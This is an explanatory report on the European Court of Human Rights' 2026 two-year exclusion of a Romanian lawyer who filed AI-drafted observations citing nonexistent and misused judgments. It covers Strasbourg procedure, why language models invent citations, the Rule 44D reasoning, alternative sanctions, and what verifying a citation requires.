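# International Courts and AI-Drafted Submissions: The 2026 Strasbourg Lawyer Ban and the Duty to Check Case Law

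## International courts, the people who plead before them, and invented case law

On 13 November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing or assisting anyone before the Court. The lawyer had used AI tools to draft written arguments that cited nonexistent judgments and paragraphs, as the Court announced in *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026).

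### Standing courts, staff tribunals and arbitral tribunals

An international court gets its authority from an agreement between states, usually a treaty, rather than from one country's constitution and laws, and it applies law that binds more than one state. The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) hears complaints that one of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It is a standing court, which means it has permanent judges, a permanent staff and a published set of rules, and continues to operate after any one case ends.

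The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg is a standing court too, but most of its cases are questions from national judges who are unsure what EU law means. These references made up 580 of the 889 cases it received in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The Hague has the International Court of Justice, where states sue each other, and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. The Caribbean Court of Justice in Port of Spain interprets the treaty behind the Caribbean Community's single market and is also the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries.

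Staff tribunals hear employment disputes within international organisations. An official dismissed by the United Nations generally cannot sue in a national labour court, because the organisation has immunity there. The UN therefore has its own staff tribunals, and the International Labour Organization runs one that also serves dozens of other bodies.

An arbitral tribunal exists for a single dispute. Two companies, or an investor and a state, agree to let private arbitrators (usually one or three) decide it. The arbitrators' job ends when they issue an award.

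No international bar licenses everyone who pleads before international courts and tribunals, so discipline depends largely on each body's own powers. The Strasbourg Court expects the same lawyers to appear again and can refuse to hear them, whereas an arbitral tribunal has no future cases to exclude them from.

### A Strasbourg case, from the form to the judgment

A person who wants to complain to Strasbourg must first try the remedies available at home, and then has four months to send in the Court's application form. Rule 47 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) requires a short statement of the facts, the alleged violations and supporting arguments, and how the applicant has met the conditions for applying. The applicant may attach up to 20 extra pages. Applicants do not need a lawyer at this stage, and Rule 47 does not require them to cite case law, though they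 may.

Many applications end at this stage or very soon after. In 2025 the Court closed 8,300 of them administratively, without a judge's decision, and 93% of those did not meet the requirements of Rule 47, according to the Court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). Another 31,800 applications went to judges. The Court's staff had marked 22,750 of these, about seven in ten, as probably inadmissible and suitable for a single judge.

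A single judge can reject an application with brief reasons, and the decision is final. Before the judge sees the file, a lawyer in the Registry, the Court's permanent staff, goes through the form complaint by complaint and prepares a proposed decision, as Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz of the Registry explained in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026). The government has no part in this stage, so only people inside the Court are in a position to notice if an application cites an invented judgment.

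The Court sends applications it has not already rejected to the government for a reply. It gave governments notice of 11,587 applications in 2025, and notice changes the applicant's position in two ways.

One change concerns representation. Rule 36 lets people apply alone, but once the government has notice of the application, the applicant "should" have a representative unless the President of the Chamber (the presiding judge) decides otherwise. The requirement is stricter at a hearing, where applicants may argue their own case only exceptionally. The representative must be a lawyer who has the right to practise in one of the Convention states and lives in one of them, or another person whom the President of the Chamber approves. A lawyer from Iași who has the right to practise in Romania therefore needs no special Strasbourg licence.

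The language rules also change at notice. Before then, an applicant may write in an official language of any Convention state. Afterwards, everything must be in English or French unless the President of the Chamber allows the applicant to continue in another language. A lawyer who filled in the form in Romanian may then have to argue the law in a foreign language.

The two sides then submit written arguments, called observations. The government files first and the applicant answers. Each side addresses the facts, whether the application is admissible, and whether the state violated the Convention. Lawyers cite most of their case law in these observations. The Convention's articles are short and general, so lawyers learn what a phrase like "degrading treatment" covers from the judgments that have applied it. The Court may depart from its earlier judgments but does so only for good reason,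 so a precedent on the right point can greatly strengthen an argument.

The Court works from templates when the law is well settled and the complaints are repetitive, such as those about overcrowded prisons or trials that lasted years. In these cases, it regards government observations as unnecessary unless they dispute the facts. Committees of three judges decide most such cases. In 2025, committees delivered 622 judgments covering 5,985 applications. Chambers of seven judges, which take the more contested cases, delivered 286 judgments. The Romanian lawyer's observations were before a Chamber, where legal argument matters most.

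An invented Strasbourg judgment cited in a Chamber case will reach people who work with the real ones every day. The government's lawyers read the applicant's observations because they may have to answer them. One of the judges, the judge rapporteur, manages the file and submits reports and drafts to the others. Lawyers of the Registry prepare the cases and often draft the judgments on the rapporteur's instructions, according to a 2015 post on the academic blog Strasbourg Observers. The Registry also has a case-law department under an official called the Jurisconsult. According to the Court's *How the Court works*, this department supports the judges with research, keeps ready-made citations of key judgments, and runs HUDOC, the free public database of the Court's case law.

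That makes discovery likely, but it takes time, and the Court has little to spare. Judges had 59,800 applications waiting on 31 October 2026, up 12% since January, according to the Court's *Statistics* (2026).

A false citation that nobody caught would be hard to correct. Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law at University College London, told a Council of Europe drafting group in May 2026 that people reach Strasbourg only as a last resort and cannot challenge its judgments afterwards. A party can ask for a Chamber judgment to be referred to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, though a panel of five judges decides whether to take the case. Fikfak was talking about the Court's own use of AI, but her point applies equally to errors in a party's observations, because a judgment against one state also guides courts in the other 45.

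### Rules, practice directions and guidance

Courts' instructions to the people who appear before them differ in authority, and it matters a good deal how much authority an instruction about AI has.

A rule of court is binding procedural law. The Strasbourg judges adopt and amend their court's rules in plenary session. These rules include Rule 36, on representation, and Rule 44D, under which the President excluded the Romanian lawyer.

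Practice directions explain in detail how to prepare and file documents. The President of the Court can issue them under Rule 32, so they are quicker to change than rules. On 1 July 2026 the Court announced a *Revised Practice Direction on the Institution of proceedings* (2026), which sets out when former Registry staff may represent applicants and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under Rule 38, observations that breach a practice direction stay out of the case file unless the President of the Chamber decides otherwise. The direction on written pleadings, in the September 2025 edition of the rules, specifies margins (at least 3.5 cm) and type size and calls for a summary if a pleading exceeds 30 pages, but it contains no instruction to check that the cited cases exist.

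Guidance explains or recommends. A leaflet for applicants from the European Court of Human Rights expressly states that it does not bind the Court. Ignoring guidance is not in itself a breach, although a court may later cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful lawyer should have known.

### Why a language model invents a citation

A fabricated citation is a reference to a judgment, paragraph or quotation that does not exist. Many writers, including the Strasbourg Court, call it "hallucinated" when an AI tool has produced it. A model produces these citations by the same process as its good sentences, although the word suggests a malfunction.

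A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by adding likely text to what is already there. The Strasbourg citation *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* [GC], no. 30696/09, § 263 consists of the applicant's initials, the states, a mark for the Grand Chamber, a number ending in the year of the application, and a paragraph number. Thousands of legal texts contain citations in this format, so a model learns the format very well. But it can't work out from asylum law that the application number begins with 30696 rather than 30996, or that the paragraph is 263 rather than 236. Unless the model has learned that particular citation from its training, it fills in details that look right.

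Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They considered an imaginary test in which a model's own probabilities serve to sort a half-and-half mix of true and false statements. With some correction terms, they proved that

(rate of errors when writing) ≳ 2 × (rate of errors when sorting).

A model that cannot tell real citations from fake ones will therefore write fake ones. Telling true from false is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. For facts like these, they expect the error rate after the first stage of training to be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once,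 the model should get at least a fifth wrong. Application numbers and paragraph numbers seem similar to birthdays in this respect. A landmark judgment appears in thousands of documents, so a model may well reproduce it correctly, but a minor decision from 2009 may appear almost nowhere outside HUDOC.

Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can make this worse, since it tends to reward confident, well-formed answers.

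*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows on a small scale that a correctly formed citation may not refer to a real case. A legal model earned an automatic reward for producing citations, and the average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. In a set of 84 test answers, a program found 12 case names, and all 12 passed a check of their structure. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern, and others resembled the names of famous cases. The structural check could not be used to determine which cases were real, because that requires looking them up in a database.

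How often models invent legal citations varies widely by model. On Thai statutes, *NitiBench+* (2026) found that 13 commercial models working from memory invented almost no sections, while several small open models invented around a fifth of those they cited. The commercial models' low rates may not carry over to Strasbourg, because a statute book is a closed list of numbered sections, while the Court's case law is a far larger and looser body of names, numbers and paragraphs. On case law, *LegalCiteBench* (2026) found that models working without search often supplied plausible but wrong authorities.

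Connecting the model to a search tool is the obvious remedy for invented references, but it does not reliably prevent them. The tool finds relevant documents and gives the model passages to use in its answer. If every reference comes straight from a fixed collection, invented links are impossible by design, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out. Commercial products are seldom so strict, and some still write references from memory. Even after a successful search, the model usually retypes the reference instead of copying it, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that this can corrupt the details. For academic references, *GhostCite* (2026) found that switching on web search had no consistent effect across models. Legal research tools with search do better than general models without it, but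 in one evaluation cited by *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) they still went wrong on at least one query in six.

Search also does little to stop a model from misreading the right judgment once it has found it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes how models given the authentic text can still misstate what a court decided or read it too broadly. The result is a misused citation, a reference to a real judgment that is irrelevant to the argument or contradicts it. Anyone who looks it up in HUDOC will find a case with the right name and number, and will have to read the judgment to see the problem.

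## What the lawyer filed and what the Strasbourg Court found

The Romanian lawyer, one of two representatives in the case, filed observations containing many fabricated and misused citations. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from a two-page press release that the European Court of Human Rights issued on 18 November 2026, five days after the decision. The Registry writes these releases and they do not bind the Court, so this one is only a summary of the Chamber's reasoning, with some large gaps.

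### The errors

The Chamber found that the lawyer had cited cases that do not exist, as well as paragraphs that do not appear in the genuine judgments and decisions she named. She had also cited existing case law that was irrelevant to her point or plainly contradicted it.

The press release contains no examples, but the asylum judgment *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* can illustrate the differences. An invented case would have an equally convincing name and number, but the judgment would not exist. An invented paragraph would be a passage attributed to *M.S.S.* that the Grand Chamber never wrote. A lawyer would misuse the judgment by citing it to show that a state may return asylum seekers to Greece without asking what conditions they would face there, even though the Court found that Belgium had violated the Convention by returning one.

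An invented case leaves an argument without support. An invented paragraph attributed to a real case does the same but is probably harder to notice, since the judges will recognise the case name and may have no reason to doubt the rest. Citing a real judgment that contradicts the argument can harm the client more directly, because it points the judges to a precedent for the other side.

Misused citations are also the error least specific to AI, since lawyers were overstating what precedents supported long before language models existed. The Chamber counted these errors along with the fabricated citations, so the lawyer would have needed to do more than confirm that every case she cited existed.

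### The lawyer's explanation

The lawyer acknowledged using AI tools to draft the observations and called the mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". Hodea (2026), in *O avocată din România, interzisă doi ani la CEDO din cauza AI-ului*, a report for the Romanian newspaper *Cotidianul*, wrote that the lawyer admitted using AI when confronted with the findings. The Court's press release does not give the timing of her admission, so it is unclear whether she had volunteered the information earlier.

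The Chamber found "a pattern of numerous, repeated, substantive errors". Calling these "citation errors" would understate them, because the term suggests a slip such as writing paragraph 236 instead of 263, where the precedent still supports the argument and the lawyer can easily correct the number. Correcting a reference does not solve the problem when the case does not exist or the judgment contradicts the argument.

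She also admitted that she had not sufficiently checked all the case law she had cited. The Chamber called this an understatement and concluded that she had not checked some of the references at all. The errors themselves supported this conclusion, since many were repetitive and a cursory check of HUDOC would have revealed them.

The Chamber's inference is very strong for the invented cases, because a lawyer who searched for a judgment and found nothing would be unlikely to leave it in the text, let alone cite it again. The inference is weaker for the misused citations, since a hurried lawyer can open the right judgment and misread it. But the Chamber drew its conclusion only about "certain" references, and the invented cases were enough to support that.

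### From a duty of competence to a two-year exclusion

The Chamber's reasoning starts with lawyers' duty to act as reasonably competent professionals, whether or not they use AI. This duty comes from Romania's Legal Profession Act (Law no. 51/1995), the other rules governing the profession and the Court's own case law. Before the Court, lawyers must also show "a high level of professional prudence". An editorial in the magazine of the national bar association, UNBR (2025), called the Act the foundation on which the Romanian legal profession had been rebuilt.

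The practice direction on written pleadings did not mention AI, so the Chamber relied heavily on these general standards. Citing Romanian law as well as its own case law also made its decision easier to defend as fair, because a lawyer could hardly claim to be surprised that her profession at home expected competence, even if Strasbourg had never warned her about AI.

The Chamber concluded from this general duty that the lawyer should have independently and carefully checked all AI-generated case-law references and arguments against authoritative sources, such as HUDOC, before filing. An independent check presumably excludes asking the same chatbot whether its citations are real. Checking the arguments matters too, because a lawyer can confirm every reference and still file an argument that the cited judgments do not support.

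The Chamber moves from requiring reasonable competence to requiring lawyers to check everything, which is a stricter standard. Competent lawyers do sometimes take a citation from a respected textbook without opening the judgment. The best defence of the Chamber's position is that a textbook writer has probably read the case, whereas a language model can cite a case that doesn't exist. The stricter standard made no difference to this lawyer, who had failed to meet a much lower one. It could matter to someone who checks forty references and misses the forty-first, though the Chamber's contrast between a pattern of errors and "isolated citation mistakes" suggests that such a lawyer would be in far less trouble.

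The Chamber also found that the lawyer had not checked some references at all. It concluded that her conduct had prejudiced the administration of justice, because the Court had to spend considerable time verifying the observations, start exclusion proceedings, and correspond extensively with the others involved. The Chamber considered all this work incompatible with the Court's real functions under the Convention.

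Part of this reasoning is circular. The Court spent time on the exclusion proceedings and related correspondence because it was considering whether to exclude her. If that time counts as prejudice, every attempt to exclude a lawyer will partly justify itself. The time spent on verification is a stronger example of prejudice, since the Court would have lost it even if it had never considered a sanction. Given the Court's backlog, that work took time away from other people's cases. The harm the Chamber described was lost time. The press release mentions no ruling influenced by a false citation and no finding that the lawyer meant to deceive anyone.

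"All things considered", the Chamber concluded that her conduct amounted to the "exceptional circumstances" that Rule 44D requires for an exclusion.

The press release does not rank these steps, but the finding that some references went entirely unchecked seems to matter most. The duty to check was probably not much in dispute, since the lawyer had conceded that her checks were insufficient. Any badly prepared pleading can waste a court's time, and it would be odd to call bad pleadings exceptional. Not checking a reference at all is a more serious failure than looking it up and misreading it, and this lawyer had presented the result to an international court as a statement of its own law.

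Her fault was therefore failing to check the citations. *Cotidianul* reported in its headline that she was barred "because of AI", which is natural shorthand but misplaces the blame. A duty to verify AI output before filing it makes sense only if lawyers may use AI. Nothing in the press release suggests that the Chamber faulted her for using the tools or for failing to tell the Court about them. The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer who copied invented judgments from a blog or a trainee's memo, though AI makes it much easier to produce such citations in quantity and makes them look polished.

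### Comments, proposal, decision and notice

After the Chamber found the errors, the Court invited the lawyer, the Romanian Government, the national bar association and the Iași Bar Association to comment on the proposed exclusion. It circulated the comments it received and invited replies. The Iași Bar sent no comments, for reasons that are unknown, and the proceedings continued. The Court has given dates only for the end of the process.

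The Chamber that had dealt with the faulty observations then sent a reasoned proposal for a two-year exclusion to the President, who had the power to decide. The President approved it on 13 November. A report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *Yapay zekanın ürettiği gerçek dışı içtihatlara başvuran avukat*, names the President as Mattias Guyomar.

The Court notified the lawyer of the decision and the reasons for it. It also informed the applicants, the Government and both bar associations. The public announcement followed on 18 November and did not name her.

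The French version of the press release, the European Court of Human Rights' *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026), is more explicit that the exclusion order covers pending as well as future applications. The lawyer therefore had to give up this case and any others she had before the Court. If the two years run from the date of the decision, they end in November 2028, though the Court could restore her rights under Rule 44D.

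The order does not affect the second representative, so the applicants still had one of the two people they had chosen. In its press release, the Court attributes the observations to the excluded lawyer alone and does not say whether her colleague read them before she filed them.

### What the Court did not disclose, and reactions in Romania

The press release calls the errors "numerous" but does not give a number or separate invented cases, invented paragraphs and misused citations. It also does not identify the AI tools, the application, or the date on which the lawyer filed the observations. It is unclear whether the Government's lawyers, the Registry or a judge first noticed the problem.

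Some of these gaps make the decision harder to apply to other lawyers. A lawyer who relied on a specialist research product with a search function might have had somewhat better grounds for trusting it than one who used a general chatbot, although both would still have had to check the results. It would also help to know how the lawyer responded when the errors came to light. Prompt corrections might have counted in her favour, and describing invented judgments as "inaccuracies" probably did not, but the press release does not explain how the Chamber arrived at two years. It also leaves out what the Government and the national bar association said about the proposed exclusion, and whether the applicants had a chance to replace the faulty observations.

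The early coverage in Romania did not fill these gaps. Hodea, writing the day after the announcement, relied on the Court's press release as reported by the news site HotNews and quoted no reaction from the Government or either bar association. Hodea did point out that the exclusion does not automatically end the lawyer's right to practise in Romania. She can still represent clients in court there unless the Romanian authorities take action of their own.

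The Romanian bar had noticed AI before the ban. The 2025 anniversary editorial listed AI among the forces pushing the profession into a new and unstable era. That year UNBR (2025) also published a brochure from a conference on defending the profession at the "digital frontier", where one speaker, Daniel Fenechiu, said that ChatGPT "is the friend of many lawyers".

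## The power to exclude a lawyer and the milder measures available

Rule 44D allowed the President of the Strasbourg Court to bar the Romanian lawyer from all cases there, including those in which nobody had complained about her work. This is the Court's heaviest measure against a representative, and the rule in its present form dates only from February 2022. The Court also has milder measures, though some of them hurt the client more than the lawyer.

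### What Rule 44D requires

Under the rules of the European Court of Human Rights, the President decides whether to exclude a lawyer, but can do so only if a Chamber proposes it. Both must give reasons. A three-judge committee that finds invented judgments in a routine prison case would presumably have to persuade a Chamber to take up the matter.

This arrangement gives the lawyer some protection, because the judges whose time she wasted don't make the final decision. But Rule 44D provides no appeal if the President agrees with them.

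The lawyer, any government concerned and any bar association concerned must have a chance to comment before the President decides. They do not have to comment, so the Iași Bar's silence did not hold up the proceedings. Including the government is a little odd because it is the applicant's opponent, which meant Romania could comment on whether the other side should lose one of its lawyers. A government may have useful information, for example about a criminal investigation into forged documents, but it may also want to be rid of a lawyer who keeps suing it. The applicants themselves have no right under Rule 44D to comment or to be told about the decision, although the Court did inform them in the Romanian case.

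The rule covers the conduct of an "advocate", or of a non-lawyer whom the President of the Chamber has approved as an applicant's representative. Conduct is broader than submissions and would include, for instance, hiding a client's death from the Court.

Rule 44D does not define "exceptional circumstances". The best guide is the European Court of Human Rights' *Dmytro Mykolayovych Volozhanin against Ukraine and Ruslan Mykhaylovych Znakovan against Ukraine* (2026), a Chamber decision from eight months before the ban. In it, the judges cited a 2023 decision in an Italian case and reserved the right to exclude representatives whose conduct was "systematic or otherwise aggravated". They also expected representatives to show "a high level of prudence", and the Chamber later used almost the same words about the Romanian lawyer.

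Her numerous, repeated errors could count as "systematic", although that stretches the word somewhat if they were all in one set of observations. Her failure to check some references at all fits "otherwise aggravated" better.

An exclusion order can last for a definite or an indefinite period. Under § 3, the excluded person can ask the President to restore the right to represent people, and must give reasons. This is the only way to regain that right after an indefinite order. The President consults any government and bar association concerned, and the Chamber "as appropriate", before agreeing. The rule sets no waiting period and states no criteria, so the Romanian lawyer could in theory apply at once, though she would presumably need to offer something new, such as proof that she had checked her filings in other cases.

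### The 2018 ban and the 2022 amendment

The Court had excluded a lawyer from all its cases at least once before. On 4 December 2018 it permanently barred a Ukrainian lawyer, and it explains how this happened in *Chepelenko and Others v. Ukraine* (2020).

Her clients complained that the Ukrainian authorities had not carried out court judgments in their favour. She sent the Court letters in which state bodies seemed to confirm this, but some of those bodies no longer appeared to exist. One letter from a bailiffs' office was dated July 2017, but according to the state register the office had closed in May 2006. The Court asked for the originals. In February 2018 it warned her that it could bar her. She answered that she did not meet her clients in person, had only forwarded what they posted to her, and could not verify it. She thought the Court and the government should find out whether the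 judgments remained unenforced.

A lawyer who files an unchecked AI draft is in effect relying on the same defence as the Ukrainian lawyer, since both passed on material from elsewhere and left the Court to find out whether it was real. But the Ukrainian lawyer's conduct was much worse. The Court found "fraudulent and abusive behaviour" in a number of cases. *Unprecedented lifelong exclusion of a Ukrainian lawyer* reproduces the Court's announcement, which mentioned forged documents and applications on behalf of dead people.

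The legal basis for that ban was weak. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the version of Rule 36 § 4 (b) then in force, whose wording was still the same in the 2021 edition of its rules. It allowed the President of a Chamber to direct that a lawyer "may no longer represent or assist the applicant" and that the applicant should look for another. In *ECtHR Orders Permanent Ban*, Obreja (2019) argued that these words covered only one applicant's case and that no rule allowed a permanent ban, so the Court had probably exceeded its powers. This reading is persuasive because a provision about finding the applicant a new lawyer is unlikely to grant a power over every future case.

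Obreja also objected that the Court had not published its reasons, that there was no appeal, and that the lawyer might have had no chance to defend herself. *Chepelenko*, published a year later, partly addresses the last objection, because it records the warning and her reply.

In 2021, Rule 44D served a different purpose. It was titled "Inappropriate submissions by a party" and covered representatives who made "abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix submissions". The President of the Chamber could exclude such a representative from the proceedings, refuse all or part of the submissions, or make any other appropriate order. These powers too applied to one case at a time.

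The judges rearranged these powers on 7 February 2022. They moved the provision on bad submissions into Rule 36 § 4 (b) and dropped its express power to exclude the representative. They put removal from a single case into Rule 36 § 4 (c), limited it to "those proceedings", and gave the representative a right to comment first. They also rewrote Rule 44D as a power to exclude someone from all cases, which requires reasons and consultation and allows the person to be readmitted later.

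The amendment made it easier to bar a lawyer from the whole Court and harder to remove one from a single case. In 2021 misleading submissions were enough for removal, whereas now the President of the Chamber must find exceptional circumstances. The President can still make "any other order" about misleading submissions under § 4 (b), but this probably does not include removal, because the safeguards in § 4 (c) would then have little point.

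The 2022 text answers Obreja's main objection, about the missing legal basis, but not the objections about appeals and publication. The Court gave the Romanian lawyer its full reasons for excluding her but gave the public only a press release.

Other international courts handle misconduct by lawyers differently. According to Obreja, the Court of Justice of the European Union can exclude a lawyer from the proceedings by reasoned order, after hearing the lawyer and the Advocate General, who advises the judges independently. The International Criminal Court has a code of conduct and a disciplinary board for counsel. The International Court of Justice had no rules on excluding counsel when Obreja wrote.

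### The milder measures and who pays for them

The measures differ a good deal in whom they hurt.

| Measure | Who decides | Ground | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of all or part of the submissions, Rule 36 § 4 (b) | President of the Chamber | Abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix submissions | The client, who loses the argument |
| Removal from one case, Rule 36 § 4 (c) | President of the Chamber | Exceptional circumstances | The lawyer, and the client who must find another |
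| Rejection of the application as an abuse, Article 35 § 3 (a) of the Convention | The judges deciding the case | Usually deliberate falsehood or concealment on an important fact | The client, who loses the case |
| Smaller reimbursement of legal costs | The judges deciding the case | Unnecessary or excessive costs | Lawyer or client, depending on the fee agreement |
| Exclusion order, Rule 44D | President of the Court, on a Chamber's proposal | Exceptional circumstances | The lawyer, and all the lawyer's Strasbourg clients |

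Refusing the submissions is the most natural response to a fabricated citation. "Misleading" describes the effect of a text, so the President of the Chamber would probably not need to prove that the lawyer meant to deceive. The President could reject only the paragraphs that depend on invented cases, but the client would then lose part of the argument, with little consequence for the lawyer. An order to file a corrected version would usually be fairer, and the power to make "any other order" seems wide enough to allow it.

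Reducing an award of costs does not always penalise the lawyer. The Court makes a losing state reimburse only legal costs that the applicant actually incurred and that were necessary and reasonable in amount. Judges could easily decide that hours spent on invented case law were unnecessary. The lawyer bears the loss if they agreed to take only what the Court awards, but a client who has already paid bears it unless the lawyer refunds the money. If the applicant loses, there is normally no award to reduce.

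Rejecting an application as an abuse is the harshest of these measures for the client. In *Volozhanin*, two Ukrainians complained about conditions in detention. One said he had spent 11 months in a Kyiv facility, but prison records showed three. The other claimed on 7 June 2021 that he was still in prison, but he had left on 11 May. Both had lawyers, but neither explained the false dates when the government pointed them out.

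The European Court of Human Rights considered whether the facts were untrue and went to "the very core of the case", whether the applicants had given a sufficient explanation, and whether they had acted intentionally. A fact belongs to the core if it could decisively influence admissibility, the merits or compensation. The false dates could have brought both men much more money. The Court drew "strong unfavourable inferences" from their silence and rejected both applications.

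Other recent rulings are just as strict about facts. In December 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected an entire application against Italy as an abuse. The applicants had complained that the authorities had not enforced seven domestic decisions, but six had been enforced more than four months before the application arrived. The judges noted that they could raise the question of abuse without waiting for the government. In May 2026 an asylum seeker in Belgium lost his case because he had falsely claimed, in a request for urgent protection, to be living on the streets (European Court of Human Rights, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Belgium*, 2026). Luna Lanckvrind, writing on Strasbourg Observers, thought this ruling had widened the idea of abuse.

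Invented Strasbourg judgments do not fit this case law well. The usual test concerns facts that the applicant knows to be false, and a lawyer who never looked up a citation does not know that it is false. Parties also have latitude in their arguments, which the judges can reject. *Volozhanin* mentions an earlier Turkish case in which the Court did not regard misquoting a Constitutional Court decision as part of the core of the case. A nonexistent Strasbourg precedent should not decide a case either, because the judges can look up their own case law.

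An invented *national* judgment would be more dangerous. An applicant might, for example, cite Romanian decisions to show that a remedy in Romania would have been useless, so the applicant did not need to try it. The Strasbourg judges are less likely to know those decisions, and the application's admissibility could depend on them. If the lawyer kept relying on an invented decision after the government had shown that it did not exist, the Court could well find abuse.

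The client would then suffer for the lawyer's conduct. The Court normally treats a representative's actions as reflecting the applicant's wishes, and leaves the applicant to sue the lawyer for malpractice at home. In *Volozhanin*, the two Ukrainian applicants lost their cases, but the decision left their lawyers free to continue representing applicants, although one had represented hundreds and the other dozens. In the Romanian case, by contrast, the Court penalised the lawyer, and the press release mentions no penalty for the applicants.

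### Hard cases

Suppose a lawyer cites fifty-one judgments and one of them does not exist. On the approach in *Volozhanin*, a single careless mistake is neither systematic nor aggravated, so an exclusion order would be very hard to justify. The President of the Chamber could reject the passage or ask for a correction. Exclusion would be easier to justify if the lawyer insisted that the judgment was real and sent the Court a forged copy, because conduct can be "otherwise aggravated" without a large number of errors.

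Governments can also file invented case law, but Rule 44D probably does not cover the agents, often ministry officials, who represent states under Rule 35. Rule 44D refers to an "advocate" or a person approved under Rule 36, and Rule 37 mentions "Agents or advocates" as if they were different people. A private advocate working for the government is probably covered, because an exclusion order stops someone from representing "a party", and the rules count states as parties.

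That distinction is not very satisfying, since an invented judgment wastes the same amount of time whoever files it. It probably exists because states expect to choose their own officials. The President of the Chamber does seem able to refuse a government's misleading submissions, because Rule 36 § 4 (b) covers the representative of "a party", although the rule's heading mentions only applicants.

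An applicant without a lawyer has no representative for the Court to exclude. The President of the Chamber could insist that the applicant find a lawyer. In an extreme case the judges could end the proceedings, as the European Court of Human Rights (2019) did in *Safiullin v. Russia* after the applicant failed to cooperate. But the Court expects more of professional lawyers than of other people, so it should be more patient with someone who trusted a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer.

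Campaign groups and academics sometimes ask to comment on a case as third-party interveners. The rules define third parties separately from parties, so a lawyer who writes for an intervener is not representing or assisting "a party". Rule 44D arguably still applies, because it refers to the advocate's conduct without saying in what role. But it would be simpler for the President of the Chamber to use the permission that private interveners need. The President can attach conditions to it, such as requiring that somebody has checked every citation, and can leave comments out of the file if the intervener breaks those conditions. The President could also refuse permission to a barred lawyer who tried to come back as an intervener.

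The order bars the lawyer from assisting as well as representing, so it also covers drafting observations for a colleague to sign, since writing someone's legal argument is assistance. A breach would be hard to prove because only the colleague's name would be on the document. The Court would probably find out only if somebody told it or the same invented judgments turned up again. A colleague who knowingly signed for a barred lawyer could also face proceedings under Rule 44D.

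A barred lawyer might also claim that helping a person fill in the application form is not yet assisting a party, because the rules define an applicant as someone who has "lodged" a complaint. The judges would be unlikely to accept this, since the order covers future applications.

Rule 36 may change. In March 2026 the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2026) commented on a proposal to amend Rules 36 and 44 so that children and other vulnerable applicants could have independent representatives. Rule 44D would clearly cover representatives who are advocates. For the others, coverage would depend on whether the Court appointed them under the paragraph that Rule 44D mentions.

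### Is two years too harsh or too lenient?

The first argument that two years is too harsh is that there is no reported finding that the lawyer meant to deceive the Court. The Chamber found the errors in her observations in one application, but the President barred her from all applications. Her other clients also lose her as their lawyer, even if she checked every citation in their cases. An obvious alternative under Rule 36 § 4 (c) was to remove her from this case and warn her about the rest.

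The main reply is that removing her from one case would have left the Registry to check everything she wrote in the others. The Chamber had found that she filed some references without checking them at all, so the Court had good reason to distrust whatever else she had filed or would file. The order also leaves her free to work in Romania, and she can ask for her rights back early.

The Court's leniency in *Volozhanin* is harder to explain. In March, two experienced lawyers had filed false dates that could have increased their clients' compensation, and the Court only reminded them of Rule 44D. Eight months later, it excluded a lawyer who may only have been careless. The difference is partly that the Court could deal with the false dates by rejecting the applications, whereas rejecting the Romanian application would have punished people who probably didn't know that the case law was invented.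 That explains why the Court acted against the lawyer in November, but not why it did nothing more about the lawyers in March.

The permanent ban of 2018 supports the view that two years is too lenient. Two years is also not long in a court where cases often last several years. A lawyer who has one case in Strasbourg every five years might hardly notice the exclusion, especially since the Court did not publish her name. The rules on representatives do not mention fines.

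The permanent ban in 2018 followed forged documents in several cases, applications on behalf of dead people, and a warning. If carelessness also led to a permanent ban, the Court would have no harsher penalty left for forgery. The omission of the lawyer's name matters less than it may seem, because both bar associations know who she is. A two-year ban could ruin a specialist but barely affect a lawyer who rarely appears before the Court, so the President can adjust the length to allow for this.

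On the published facts, a two-year ban looks severe but defensible. It is easiest to defend if the lawyer had many other cases pending, because the Court would then have had much more unreliable work to worry about. If this was her only case, removing her from it would have achieved most of the same benefit, and the rest of the ban would mainly punish her and warn other lawyers.

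## What checking a citation requires

The European Court of Human Rights barred the Romanian lawyer from appearing before it because she had not checked her citations, but its press release does not specify how thorough a check must be. A complete check covers five questions, each exposing a different kind of error.

| Question | Error it exposes | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | An invented judgment | Search a database |
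| Do the name, number and date match? | A real name with a false number, or with another case's number | Compare the citation with the database record |
| Does the cited paragraph exist? | A paragraph number beyond the end of the judgment | Open the judgment |
| Does the paragraph support the claim? | An invented quotation or a misused citation | Read the paragraph and the passages around it |
| Is the judgment still good law? | A judgment that the Court has replaced or departed from | Research the later case law |

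A database lookup shows whether a case exists and whether its details match the citation. Finding the cited paragraph is almost as easy, because Strasbourg judgments number their paragraphs. But somebody has to read the judgment to tell whether it supports the argument. They also have to know the later case law to tell whether the Court would still follow it.

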